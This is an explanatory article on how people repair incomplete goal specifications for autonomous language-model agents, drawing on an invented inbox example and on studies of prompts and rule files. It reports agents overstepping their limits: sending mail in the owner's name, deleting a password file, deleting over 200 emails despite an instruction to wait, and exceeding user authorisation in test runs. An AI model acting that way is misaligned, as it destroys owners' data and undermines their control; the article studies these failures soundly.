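# How people repair an incomplete goal for an autonomous agent, one exception at a time

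## What an incomplete goal is and how the cycle of repair works

An autonomous agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no supervision between them. Agents that run on large language models now sort mail, edit files and write software for their owners. People tell an agent what they want through a goal specification, which can be a sentence, a list of instructions, or a rule for scoring the agent's behaviour.

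When people write a goal for an autonomous agent, they leave things out. They know more about what they want than they think to write down, and they have never had to put some of it into words. They usually fix this by letting the agent work, seeing it do something unwelcome, and adding a clause to the goal. A patch is a change made in response to a particular failure, real or imagined.

### One inbox, five instructions

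Suppose a person tells an e-mail agent to empty their inbox by six each evening. The example is invented, but people have had very similar trouble with real agents.

| Version | Instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty my inbox by six each evening. | Deletes every message. |
| 2 | Empty my inbox by six each evening, but do not delete anything. | Archives every message, including a question from the landlord that the owner has not answered. |
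| 3 | Empty my inbox by six each evening, but do not delete anything, and leave any message that is waiting for my answer. | Answers the landlord in the owner's name, then archives the question. |
| 4 | Empty my inbox by six each evening, but do not delete anything, leave any message that is waiting for my answer, and do not send anything in my name. | Archives an unopened notice that tomorrow's flight leaves three hours early. |
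| 5 | Empty my inbox by six each evening, but do not delete anything, leave any message that is waiting for my answer, do not send anything in my name, and do not archive anything I have not opened. | |

All four results follow the instruction literally. The reply to the landlord is a loophole, which is behaviour that satisfies the words of a goal but defeats its purpose. Once the agent had replied, the message was no longer waiting for an answer.

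Some of the clauses are exceptions and others are bans. "Leave any message that is waiting for my answer" is an exception, which keeps the general instruction but removes some cases from it. "Do not delete anything" is a ban. The inbox must still be empty at six, but the agent can't delete messages to empty it. The owner made the last clause a ban too, when they needed an exception. The agent may not archive unopened mail but must still get it out of the inbox, so it can snooze a message, which hides it until a later hour, and snooze it again the next day. People also do this with their own mail. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, admits that for years he cleared his inbox daily mostly by snoozing, until he was probably spending more time managing mail than answering it.

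### The steps of the loop

The owner of the inbox writes a goal, runs the agent, notices a problem, diagnoses it, patches the goal and runs the agent again. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe the same routine among developers who build products on language models. The developers start with a minimal prompt, watch for output that violates their expectations, and add instructions. Each step can go wrong in a different way.

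When people write a goal for an agent, some omissions are easier to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed either the goal, the context or the constraints (what the agent may not touch, or needs permission for) from 48 computer tasks. Agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs with full instructions, 13.8% without the goal and 77.5% without the constraints. So a person who forgets to say what they want will probably find out at once, but they may not notice a missing constraint, because the work still looks finished.

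A trial run may be too easy to reveal what the goal is missing, as when a quiet week brings no flight changes. The agent may also do harm before anyone can patch the goal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a small folder that held some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three deleted the password file. A clause added afterwards would protect only similar files in later runs.

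**Notice.** Yang and colleagues worked out how many cases a developer must inspect to find a missing requirement. Let p be the chance that a single case reveals the gap. It is the product of three numbers: how often the requirement is relevant, how often the agent then violates it, and how often the person spots the violation. The chance of seeing nothing in N independent cases is (1 − p)^N, so to find the gap with probability P one needs

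N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p).

If a requirement matters in 20% of cases and the agent violates it in half of those, a person who never misses a violation catches one in any given case with probability p = 0.1. That person needs 29 cases to be 95% sure of catching at least one. A person who misses half of the violations needs 59. The formula fits real mail less well, because flight notices cluster around trips instead of arriving at random.

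More severe failures may also be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users of agents, who rated them that way. These ratings reflect the users' impressions of written scenarios, and the study did not test which failures they would have caught.

**Diagnose.** The owner must decide why the bad result happened, and a wrong answer produces a clause for a problem that isn't there.

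The new words in a **patch** can be too narrow, too broad or of the wrong type. For example, "Do not delete anything" saves the landlord's letter but also every piece of spam.

The person then runs the agent again, but one good evening after a patch is weak evidence that the patch works, because the kind of message that caused the problem may not have come in. The agent may also have changed in the meantime. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of two families of 2024 models. When a prompt left a requirement unstated, an update cut the model's compliance with it by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the share for stated requirements.

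### Three causes of a bad result

The AI laboratory DeepMind distinguishes the designer's wishes, the blueprint they hand over, and the system's actual behaviour, according to a summary in Analytics India Magazine. A bad result can come from an omission, where the blueprint lacks something the designer wanted, or from non-compliance, where the blueprint is clear but the system does not follow it. A third possibility is that the designer changes their mind.

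A better clause helps only when the instructions left something out, but in that case it can work very well. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the instructions stated them and in 4.7% when they did not. The 4.7% figure is a poor guide to everyday work, since the researchers had stocked the tasks with tempting tools that opened forbidden material, but the comparison is between versions of the same tasks. Qu and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They deleted one block of text, which stated what the user had consented to, from otherwise identical prompts for the coding agent Claude Code, and the share of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. In both studies the researchers already knew which clause was missing, whereas an ordinary owner has to discover it.

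An agent that disregards a complete instruction can look much like one given an incomplete goal. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox. Her safeguard, as quoted by TechBriefly (2026), was "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her real one. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, the real inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked in the trial. He also mentions "compaction", the shortening of an agent's working record when it grows too long. Yue's instruction was already complete, so locking the delete function would have helped more than repeating the instruction, which the agent could have disregarded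 again.

Nobody has measured well how common this is. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, and 13.0% of them concerned an explicit instruction that the agent ignored. This is a share of complaints from people who chose to post, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. The broader category of complaints, about agents that depart from instructions or agreed plans, fell from 31% to 21% of the total between January 2025 and June 2026.

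Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents overstepped what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, and that more reasoning effort made almost no difference. But their cases don't clearly separate omissions by the user from non-compliance by the agent. In one, the user lets the agent consult an online forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's code there. The agent may have broken an instruction, or the user may have forgotten to say "read only". Agents that checked with the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% of runs against 21.6%). This is a correlation, but it suggests that checking could help in either case.

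A rough test for an incomplete goal is whether the agent had enough information to do the right thing. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) separates "Underspecified User Intent" from failures to follow a correct goal on roughly this basis. A single run can contain both kinds of failure. In a shopping task from *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failures from an agent's logs, the user asked for a black lamp when the shop had several. Later in the run, the assistant changed the order too early and locked it, so the user could not swap a backpack. The diagnosis attributes the lamp problem to the user and the backpack problem to the assistant, and names the lamp problem as the root cause.

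Designers also change their minds. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers with experience of deploying language models grade a model's output. The developers' standards shifted as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Two of the nine first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. The researchers doubted that more time would have settled the standards, because they were adapting to whatever the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), which included lay users as well as domain experts, suggests that people may only be reacting to the examples in front of them, not revising their wishes. If the owner of the inbox decides in March that newsletters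 should stay, a new clause will record the decision. That doesn't make the old instruction a mistake, and the owner could change their mind again in April.

### Rule files and reward functions

The owner of the inbox could retype the instruction every evening, but would more likely save it. Programmers save standing instructions in a rule file, a text file that a coding agent reads before it works. It is commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A patch to a rule file stays there after the task that prompted it is over. The agent reads the clause about the landlord even on evenings when the landlord hasn't written, and whoever edits the file a year later may not know why the clause is there.

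A reward function also specifies a goal, but in numbers. It assigns a value to each situation or action, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with the highest total over time. Some researchers hold that any goal can take this form, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. To patch a reward function, the owner has to decide how large a penalty or reward should be as well as what it applies to. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for an empty inbox at six and loses 20 for archiving an unanswered question. With one question in the inbox, leaving it there scores 0, archiving it scores −10, and answering it in the owner's name before archiving it scores 10. If the owner adds a penalty of 1 point for each message sent, the unwanted reply still scores 9, more than either alternative. The penalty must exceed 10 before leaving the question in the inbox scores highest, whereas a person told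 "do not send anything in my name" would not need to be told how much it matters.

### Underspecified and overspecified, exactly

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave both terms formal definitions as groundwork for a small study of people without AI training. They assume a setting without chance, and one target behaviour τ, written out as a sequence of situations and actions. A specification O is correct if τ is optimal under it. For a goal, which is a set of facts to bring about, "optimal" means the shortest plan that makes them all true. For a reward function it means the highest total, with later rewards counting for less. Then:

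- O is underspecified if some other behaviour τ′ ≠ τ is also optimal under O.
- O is overspecified if it is not underspecified, and a smaller correct specification exists that is not underspecified either.

The size of a goal is the number of facts in it. The size of a reward function is the number of fact-and-action pairs with a nonzero value.

One evening, the inbox holds a single receipt, which the owner wants in the archive, and the agent can either archive or delete it. Version 1 amounts to the goal {inbox empty}. Either action achieves this in one step, so the goal is underspecified. Version 2 amounts to {inbox empty, receipt still exists}, which only archiving achieves. But the single fact {receipt in archive} leads to the same behaviour, so version 2 is overspecified. The owner repaired the goal by adding to it, although replacing it would have produced a shorter goal.

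On the evening of the landlord's question, the label changes again. The owner wants the question left in the inbox, but leaving it there doesn't empty the inbox, so this behaviour isn't optimal under version 1 or version 2. Rani and colleagues call such a goal misspecified. The label therefore depends on the situation and the owner's wish as well as the instruction, so the same instruction can get a different label each night.

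Under the strict definition, a goal can be underspecified even when nobody minds any of the behaviours it permits. With two receipts, for example, the agent can archive either one first, so there are two optimal behaviours and the goal is underspecified. A looser definition is more useful in practice. In the looser sense, a goal is underspecified if it permits behaviour that the designer would reject, and overspecified if it contains more conditions than the wanted behaviour needs. No goal can be both in the strict sense, but version 5 is both in the looser sense because it permits endless snoozing and protects spam from deletion.

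### Two meanings of "converge"

Whether repeated patching converges depends on what "converge" means. It can mean that the chance of a new failure on the next run eventually falls below any chosen level, or that the goal's text stops growing.

Failures can become rarer while the goal's text keeps growing. Suppose that the chance of a new failure on evening n is 1/n, and that the owner adds one clause per failure and removes none. By the thousandth evening, the chance is one in a thousand and the expected number of clauses added is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. That sum grows slowly but without limit. If the chance falls faster, as 1/n², the expected number never passes 1.65. The text can also stop growing while failures continue, which happens if the owner stops checking the archive.

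## What the first version leaves out and how people find the gaps

People who write instructions tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Miller (1981) measured this in *Natural language programming* with 14 college students who had no experience with computers. The students played file clerks in a personnel office and wrote directions for a new clerk to follow. Two of the office's three files listed employees by name and the third listed them by employee number, so to find a named person's job title, the clerk first had to look up that person's number in another file.

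Each student wrote directions for the same six problems, and Miller counted the necessary actions they left out. The easiest problem was to find photographers with a superior rating, which required only one file. The 14 solutions to it omitted one action in total. The hardest was to find technicians earning at least 6 dollars an hour, as well as unmarried employees earning less than that. The 14 solutions to that problem omitted 54 actions, nearly four each, and the step from one file to another was among the most common omissions.

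Another problem called only for a list of what each employee had earned. The students still left out 17 actions, mostly looking up a figure such as the hourly pay or multiplying it by the hours worked. Miller thinks they saw working out a wage as one action and didn't care to break it down. The students said the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. They began typing almost at once and rarely went back to change anything, although they could.

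Miller could not tell whether the students knew the whole procedure but failed to write it down, or had never worked it out. The difference matters for repair because someone who knows the missing step can supply it when asked, while someone who doesn't has to discover it.

A new clerk who knew how wages work would probably have filled in the multiplication without noticing that it was missing. Other omissions are harder to fill because several answers are reasonable and the writer wants a particular one. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) looked for these omissions in requests that software developers at Google made to a tool that rewrites selected code. The requests were typically 15 words or fewer. The researchers took 72 that had produced unsatisfactory code and compared each result with the code the developer wanted, which they got from either the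 developer's feedback or the state of the file half an hour later.

In 28 of the 72 requests, the developer left out specifics, such as a name or a value, and 28 didn't say which method to use. Twelve gave too little idea of the purpose, 11 lacked background about the rest of the code, and six didn't make clear where the change should go. A request could lack two of these things. The researchers found nothing missing in five. The sample contains only failures, so it shows what kinds of information go missing but not how often.

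One developer typed "simplify this", and the tool returned simpler code that no longer did the same thing. The developer presumably wanted the code to work as before but, like Miller's students with the multiplication, saw no need to say so.

### When every fact is on the screen

Rani and colleagues expected people to leave out too much when they specified behaviour for robots, but found the opposite. They recruited 15 people online for this part of their study, and most participants in the full study had never taken an AI course. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and keep its battery charged. After each video, they specified the behaviour once as a goal, by choosing facts that should be true, and once as a reward function, by filling in a grid of points. This produced 45 goals and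 45 reward functions.

| Answer | Goals | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing superfluous | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 | 16 |
| Correct but underspecified | 0 | 4 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 24 |

Among the reward functions, overspecified answers outnumbered underspecified ones by four to one. The researchers classed no goals as underspecified, but that means less than it seems to, because they counted any goal that lacked a necessary fact as incorrect. Even so, three quarters of the incorrect goals contained facts that didn't belong there, and almost none left facts out.

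The typical mistake was to include something that was true only partway through the video. For example, a participant would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end. The robot could not satisfy such a goal, since the suitcase can't be in its grip and on the floor at once. These participants had described the course of the video rather than just its ending. In a follow-up with only five people, Rani and colleagues used new videos that marked each fact as it became false. Of the 15 resulting goals, 11 were correct, though all 11 were overspecified.

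The simple setting probably explains much of the surplus. Each task had six or seven facts, all listed on the screen. Participants could leave a fact out only by skipping it, and adding one took very little effort. The owner of an inbox gets no such list and has to think of things like notices about tomorrow's flight unprompted. Rani and colleagues warn that their participants could easily enumerate every fact, and that the result may not carry over to more complex tasks.

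Each task also had a single starting situation and no randomness. The study counted a condition as superfluous if the robot would have behaved the same way without it in that one run. By this standard, "leave any message that is waiting for my answer" is superfluous on any evening when no such message has come in. Some of what the study counts as overspecification could be useful caution if the same instructions were used on many evenings, although nothing suggests that the participants were planning for later runs.

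Novices who start from a blank page make the opposite mistake: they leave requirements out. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 30 people with little or no background in language technology wrote prompts to reproduce an existing application, such as a tic-tac-toe game or a trip-planning chatbot. Like Rani's participants, they could see the behaviour they had to specify, but they had no list to choose from. The researchers later gave half of them special training. Before it, that half left out an average of 5.6 requirements each and got 0.5 wrong.

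The two studies differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, both tested novices who were copying behaviour in front of them, and the list is the most obvious difference. A checklist may therefore be an easy way to reduce omissions, although it may also lead people to add some superfluous conditions, and someone has to think of the items first.

### What a model fills in without being told

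An omission does no harm if the agent does the right thing anyway. Yang and colleagues measured how often language models do this on three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from published prompts, a model's list of ways each task could go wrong, and mistakes in real outputs. Three people then picked the ones they considered important, and the researchers kept 20 per task.

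Each test prompt stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts, which let them compare a model's behaviour when a requirement was stated and when it was left out. Short programs or a second model checked the outputs. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the second model's verdicts matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

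The researchers counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs satisfied it even though the prompt did not mention it. That happened in 41.1% of cases. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances. One conditional requirement was that a travel adviser should warn about the weather. A model that satisfied a requirement 19 times out of 20 would fall short of 98%, so the remaining cases include some near misses.

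People who write prompts don't seem to know which requirements they need to state. Of the requirements that came from published prompts, the models met 65.2% without being told. So the writers had stated many things the model would have done anyway, while leaving out others that it would not. Listing every requirement one can think of is also risky, because Yang and colleagues also found that models follow each instruction less reliably as the list gets longer.

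The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, all since superseded. The one built for step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini, guessed the most (44.7%), so current models may well fill in more than 41.1%. They are likely to improve most on requirements that nearly everyone shares. Ma and colleagues ran their novices' prompts through an automatic prompt improver, which would add a message for a tied game without being asked. But in 51 opportunities it never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells, which was specific to that game and so could not be inferred from general knowledge of games.

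A better model can make a complete prompt more useful. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, the rank correlation between the quality of the stated requirements and the quality of the output rose from 0.71 to 0.80. They think this is because the newer model followed explicit instructions more closely. This is a single comparison of two old models, so it is only weak evidence about current ones.

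### How many cases someone has to inspect

Conditional requirements are the ones models guess least often, and they also seldom come up in a trial. In Yang and colleagues' discovery formula, N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p), a requirement that rarely applies makes p, the chance that one case reveals the gap, very small. With P, the wanted chance of finding the gap, set at 95% and N rounded up, the formula gives these results:

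| Requirement applies in | Agent then violates it | Person notices | Cases to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 50% of the time | always | 29 |
| 20% of cases | 5% of the time | always | 299 |
| 0.2% of cases | 50% of the time | always | 2,995 |
| 0.2% of cases | 50% of the time | half the time | 5,990 |

When p is small, N is about 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. A requirement that applies a hundred times less often therefore takes about a hundred times as many cases to find.

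Suppose one message in 500 is a flight-change notice, and the agent archives half of these notices unopened. An owner who gets 40 messages a day would have to check what the agent did with every message for about 75 days to be 95% sure of seeing the mistake at least once, and going through every message is the work they wanted to hand over.

Inventing cases is much faster than waiting for them. If the owner sends the inbox made-up flight notices, the requirement applies to every one, p rises to 0.5, and five notices are enough. But the owner must first think of flight notices, and requirements engineers have developed systematic ways to come up with such cases.

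The formula is too optimistic in assuming that a person has an independent chance of noticing the problem in each case, when people more often have consistent blind spots. Suppose that half of all owners always recognise a violation of the requirement in the first row of the table, and the other half never do. The average chance of noticing is 0.5, for which the formula gives 59 cases, but the first group needs only 29 and the second will never find the gap.

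### How people search in practice

Few people test this thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) followed ten people without AI expertise as they built a tutorial chatbot by writing instructions for GPT-3. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers, and three had little or no programming experience. Their tool let them try a prompt on many possible conversations. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with Qian Yang, one of the researchers, the participants instead explored prompts as opportunities arose and struggled to make systematic progress.

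They also drew large conclusions from single failures. *Who Validates the Validators?* reports that this led them to throw out prompts that may have been good. One failure proves that a gap exists, but it is weak evidence of how often the gap will matter, and a person who starts over loses what the old prompt got right.

A few successes also mislead people. In the interview, Qian Yang gives the example of someone who trusts ChatGPT with medical advice because it gave correct-sounding answers to three questions. A fault that appears in one answer out of ten has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of three answers.

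Experience with language models only partly solves this problem. *Who Validates the Validators?* also cites an earlier study in which developers and machine-learning academics seemed to generalise from a limited number of outputs, even after setting up automatic tests.

All of these people knew researchers were watching. Nam and colleagues studied professional developers' ordinary work through logs from Google's programming software. They analysed four weeks of logs from January and February 2025, for developers who used the code-rewriting tool at least 24 times in the month. After rejecting a suggestion, developers most often started typing the code themselves (33.5% of cases). They sent the tool another request in 24.3% of cases.

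Many of those further requests contained nothing new. Of about 100,000 requests, roughly 7% repeated the previous one word for word, within ten minutes and at nearly the same place in the code. In rare cases, developers sent the same request up to 13 times. Among pairs of successive requests about the same stretch of code, 20% were identical. Developers who reworded a request for the same task usually changed little of it.

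Repeating a request can be reasonable, because the same words can produce a different answer and a retry takes one click, but it can't supply missing information. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against what they expect to gain from it. The gain is small for a single edit that the developer could finish by hand in a minute. The owner of an inbox has more reason to word a clause carefully, because it will apply every evening. No comparable logs show whether owners of standing instructions actually take more care.

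Better wording would have fixed many of the failed requests, but not all. The researchers gave a language model the 72 unsatisfactory requests, along with the code the developers had wanted, and asked it to write better prompts. The tool produced the wanted code from 43 of the new prompts. The other 29 still failed, sometimes because the change was too irregular to describe briefly and sometimes because the tool's model wasn't capable enough. A second program, which had to guess the missing information from the surrounding code alone, fixed about 27% of a separate set of 33 failures, so the context held the answer in perhaps a quarter of those cases.

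### When judging the results changes the standard

The discovery formula assumes that a person has a requirement before looking for violations of it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine experienced developers checked whether a model had correctly picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets. They often did not have a requirement until they had seen outputs that violated it. Five wanted to add criteria after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

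The developers all wanted no hashtags in the output, but they meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether, while another wanted Nike on the list without the hash sign. The software turned both requests into the same automatic check, which searched the output for the hash character. That check worked only for the second developer. The first worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs. A third, unsure about the same question, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

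This means the chance of noticing a failure is not fixed, because a developer cannot spot a violation of a standard they have not yet formed. Once they form it, outputs they passed earlier become failures, and they should look at those again. Some of the nine went back and changed their grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Anyone who later used those grades to work out what the developer wanted would have got a wrong answer.

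Two of the developers graded some outputs before settling on any criteria, and both found this useful. One said that grading had revealed rules missing from the prompt. Another developer, who had started with the criteria, thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first. By the discovery formula, 20 examples give an 88% chance of revealing a gap that appears in one case out of ten, but only a 2% chance of revealing one that appears in one case out of a thousand.

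### Whether people can learn to leave out less

Ma and colleagues ran a randomised trial with their 30 novices to test whether training helps. Everyone wrote prompts for two applications, trained for 40 minutes and then wrote prompts for two more. Half, the control group, watched a video of common advice on prompting and practised with ChatGPT. The other half practised stating requirements to a chatbot tutor, which compared what they wrote with a complete reference list and hinted at what was missing. If a learner forgot the title above a game board, the tutor might ask, "What's on top of the board?" It could also build a faulty game from a vague requirement. If a learner wrote only that keys should move the pieces, it might produce a version of Tetris in which pieces could move upwards.

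The researchers scored each prompt by how many of the reference requirements it stated correctly and how well the resulting application worked. The tutored group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group's rose by 0.7 percentage points. The tutored novices' omissions fell from 5.6 to 3.2 each, though their incorrect requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7.

The improvement is large for 40 minutes of practice, but it depended on a tutor that already had the full list of requirements. An inbox owner has no such tutor, and wouldn't need one if they had the list. The novices also took the final test in the same session as their training, so the trial can't show whether the habit lasts.

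The control group's result may matter more for people who repair a goal by themselves. That group practiced by writing a prompt, looking at the output and trying again, and learned almost nothing measurable. Ma and colleagues suspect that the first prompts were too weak to learn from. When an output is wrong in many ways at once, a novice has little way to tell which missing requirement to add.

At the end of the trial, the researchers asked everyone to run one of their prompts in ChatGPT and improve it based on the output. In the control group, five of the 15 changed nothing, eight altered only wording or grammar, and two changed a requirement. In the tutored group, eight of the 15 changed a requirement. Five of those eight fully succeeded, two made partial progress, and one added an incorrect requirement.

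## What people write when they patch an instruction

When novices in Ma and colleagues' control group tried to improve a prompt, most changed only its wording or left it alone. Someone who adds a requirement also has to choose a form for it. The inbox owner has used exceptions and bans so far, but there are other forms.

| Form | Line added to the inbox instruction | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
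| Exception | Leave anything from my airline in the inbox. | The agent treated a special case like all the others. |
| Ban | Do not snooze anything. | The agent reached the goal by unwelcome means. |
| Threshold | Archive a newsletter only when it is a week old. | The agent did the right thing too soon, or too much. |
| Definition | "Waiting for my answer" means that I have not replied myself. | The agent took a word in a different sense. |
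| Example | "Can the plumber come on Tuesday?" is waiting for my answer. "Thanks, see you then" is not. | The owner recognises the cases but can't define them. |
| Order of priority | If you can't do both, leaving a message alone matters more than an empty inbox. | Two instructions clashed and the wrong one won. |
| Louder restatement | NEVER delete anything. This is mandatory. | The agent disregarded an instruction it already had. |
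| Catch-all | Use common sense about anything I would hate to miss. | The owner expects failures they can't list. |

Studies of how people change instructions sort the changes by type of edit, subject or purpose. The list of forms used here is only a convenient way to order the examples and doesn't come from those studies. Some clauses fit more than one row.

Two forms of patch can fix the same failure but have different side effects. When the agent replied to the landlord and then archived the question, the owner banned it from sending anything. The definition in the table would also have kept the question in the inbox, because the agent's own reply would no longer count as an answer. But the agent could still have written to the landlord. The ban prevents both the archiving and the reply, but it also rules out routine replies that the owner might have been glad to hand over.

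A ban can also make a conflict worse. Under version 5 of the instruction, the agent can snooze unopened mail to clear the inbox. If the owner bans snoozing, the agent still has to get the mail out, and its next method may be worse, such as marking the mail as spam. The order of priority removes this requirement because it allows the inbox to stay full.

People restate instructions more forcefully, even though a restatement adds no information and so can't repair an omission. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7,310 rules from the rule files of 83 open-source projects built with AI code editors, in which a language model writes and changes the code. Under one rule, agents "HAVE TO" use a particular tool to generate a theme, and just printing the text of the command "is not allowed". Whoever wrote that had probably seen the agent do it. The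 collection also includes thresholds, such as a requirement that tests cover more than 80% of the code and run in under five minutes.

A catch-all instruction leaves the agent to work out what the owner did not say, so it may help with wishes that nearly everyone shares but can do little for a wish specific to one owner.

Cai and colleagues offer indirect evidence on broad clauses. For 160 rules, they measured how well a project's files complied before and after a developer added or changed the rule. Average compliance rose from 33% to 98% for rules about dependencies (the outside software a project relies on), but only from 34% to 40% for rules about documentation. They attribute the smaller rise to the breadth of the documentation rules and recommend giving each rule a definite trigger, for example requiring an update to a named document "every time files under src/api are modified". But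 the two groups of rules also differ in subject, and developers may have corrected some files by hand, so breadth may not be the reason.

### What developers change in a prompt

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 revisions that open-source developers made to prompts in 243 GitHub projects. The prompts belonged to applications that call a language model. Some revisions contained several changes, so there were 1,463 changes in total.

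| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added something new | 440 | 30.1% |
| Altered the meaning of existing text | 373 | 25.5% |
| Reworded text without altering its meaning | 254 | 17.4% |
| Removed something | 129 | 8.8% |
| Changed the layout | 116 | 7.9% |
| Corrected spelling or grammar | 71 | 4.9% |
| Other | 80 | 5.5% |

Developers added more than three times as often as they removed. Of the 942 additions, alterations and removals, 60.4% affected the instructions and constraints that surround the main task, and only two affected the statement of the task itself. Likewise, the owner of the inbox has kept "Empty my inbox by six each evening" word for word through version 5, although the demand for an empty inbox underlies every failure so far.

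The developers removed background information exactly as often as they added it, but with instructions and constraints they made nearly four additions for every removal. A developer can often see that background is out of date, but it is harder to tell whether an instruction is still preventing a problem. Finding out how long instructions survive, and what makes people delete them, would require looking at a file's whole history rather than single edits.

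When developers added an instruction, they often also reworded nearby text, added an example, or changed the layout. So a single repair may use more than one of the forms in the first table, such as a rule and an example of it.

These figures cover prompt changes made for any reason, and many of the changes were not patches. Almost 60% of the saved revisions that changed a prompt were for new features, and only 18.9% were for bug fixes. The bug fixes most often altered an existing instruction, and additions came second, which is a reason to doubt that people repair prompts mainly by adding to them. However, the comparison is shaky because a language model sorted the revisions into features and bug fixes, with a method that the researchers report is only 51% accurate.

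The developers left few notes that could settle the matter. Programmers normally attach a short message to each set of changes they save. Of 931 such messages, only 204 mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were no more specific than "Tweak prompts". Of the 62 that gave details, 40 concerned the application's particular task, as in "Add explanation of when to use SUM vs. COUNT", which is effectively a definition. Only two mentioned made-up facts in the model's output.

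### Which changes are repairs

Software engineers have long had terms that separate repairs from other changes. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to apply these terms to rule files, using a collection with more than 10,000 revisions. A corrective change responds to a failure that has happened, and a preventive change guards against one that somebody foresees. An adaptive change adjusts the instructions to new surroundings, as when the inbox's owner moves to another mail provider. A perfective change improves a clause that already works, and an additive change gives the agent something new to do, such as filing receipts.

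Corrective and preventive changes are patches. Most of the other kinds are not, although Voria and colleagues say an adaptive change can also be a correction. Their paper is a study plan with no results, but the distinction is useful because counts that mix all five kinds can't show how people respond to failure.

Cai and colleagues come closest to separating them. They surveyed 99 people who had written rules for AI code editors. Most were software developers, and 21 listed student or researcher as one of their roles. Of the 99, 77 said they change their rules to correct AI errors, and 48 said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. The researchers' invitations reached 2,140 people, so those with strong views about rules may be overrepresented among the few who answered.

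The rule files themselves show a very different pattern. Cai and colleagues found 1,540 changes to rules in the projects' histories and could establish a reason for 511. Only 32 of these (6.3%) corrected AI errors. In 150, developers extended the rules to new parts of the project or new editor features, and in 134 they added background knowledge.

Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to negativity bias, in which developers remember the irritation of correcting an AI better than the routine work of extending a file. That may be part of it, but the two figures also measure different things. A developer who made one correction and nine extensions could truthfully tick "correction" in the survey, though only one of those ten changes was a correction. The count of corrections is probably also low because the researchers could identify a reason only from a matching change elsewhere in the project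 or an informative message. If a developer sees the agent misbehave, adds a rule and saves it under the message "update rules", there is neither, and the change would be among the 1,029 without a known reason.

According to the paper's abstract, developers typically correct errors by adding new prohibitions rather than editing old rules. This is based on the 32 corrections in the rule files, not on the survey, and 22 of those corrections were new rules. The result partly follows from how the researchers defined a correction, which was a change that introduced a prohibition or whose message mentioned a fix. They classified changes that removed ambiguity or restricted overly broad behaviour as refinements, though many of those would also count as patches.

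| Reason for the change | Rule added | Rule edited | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Refinement | 32 | 52 | 6 |
| Both together | 54 | 59 | 9 |

When the two categories are combined, developers edited an old rule slightly more often than they wrote a new one. The combined total is too high because refinement also includes changes of tone and format, but the result agrees with the bug fixes that Tafreshipour and colleagues counted, where alterations were most common. Neither study establishes that developers usually repair a rule by adding a new prohibition, though they may well do so after a striking error. Both studies found that developers seldom repair a rule by deleting it.

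### Fitting a patch into the old text

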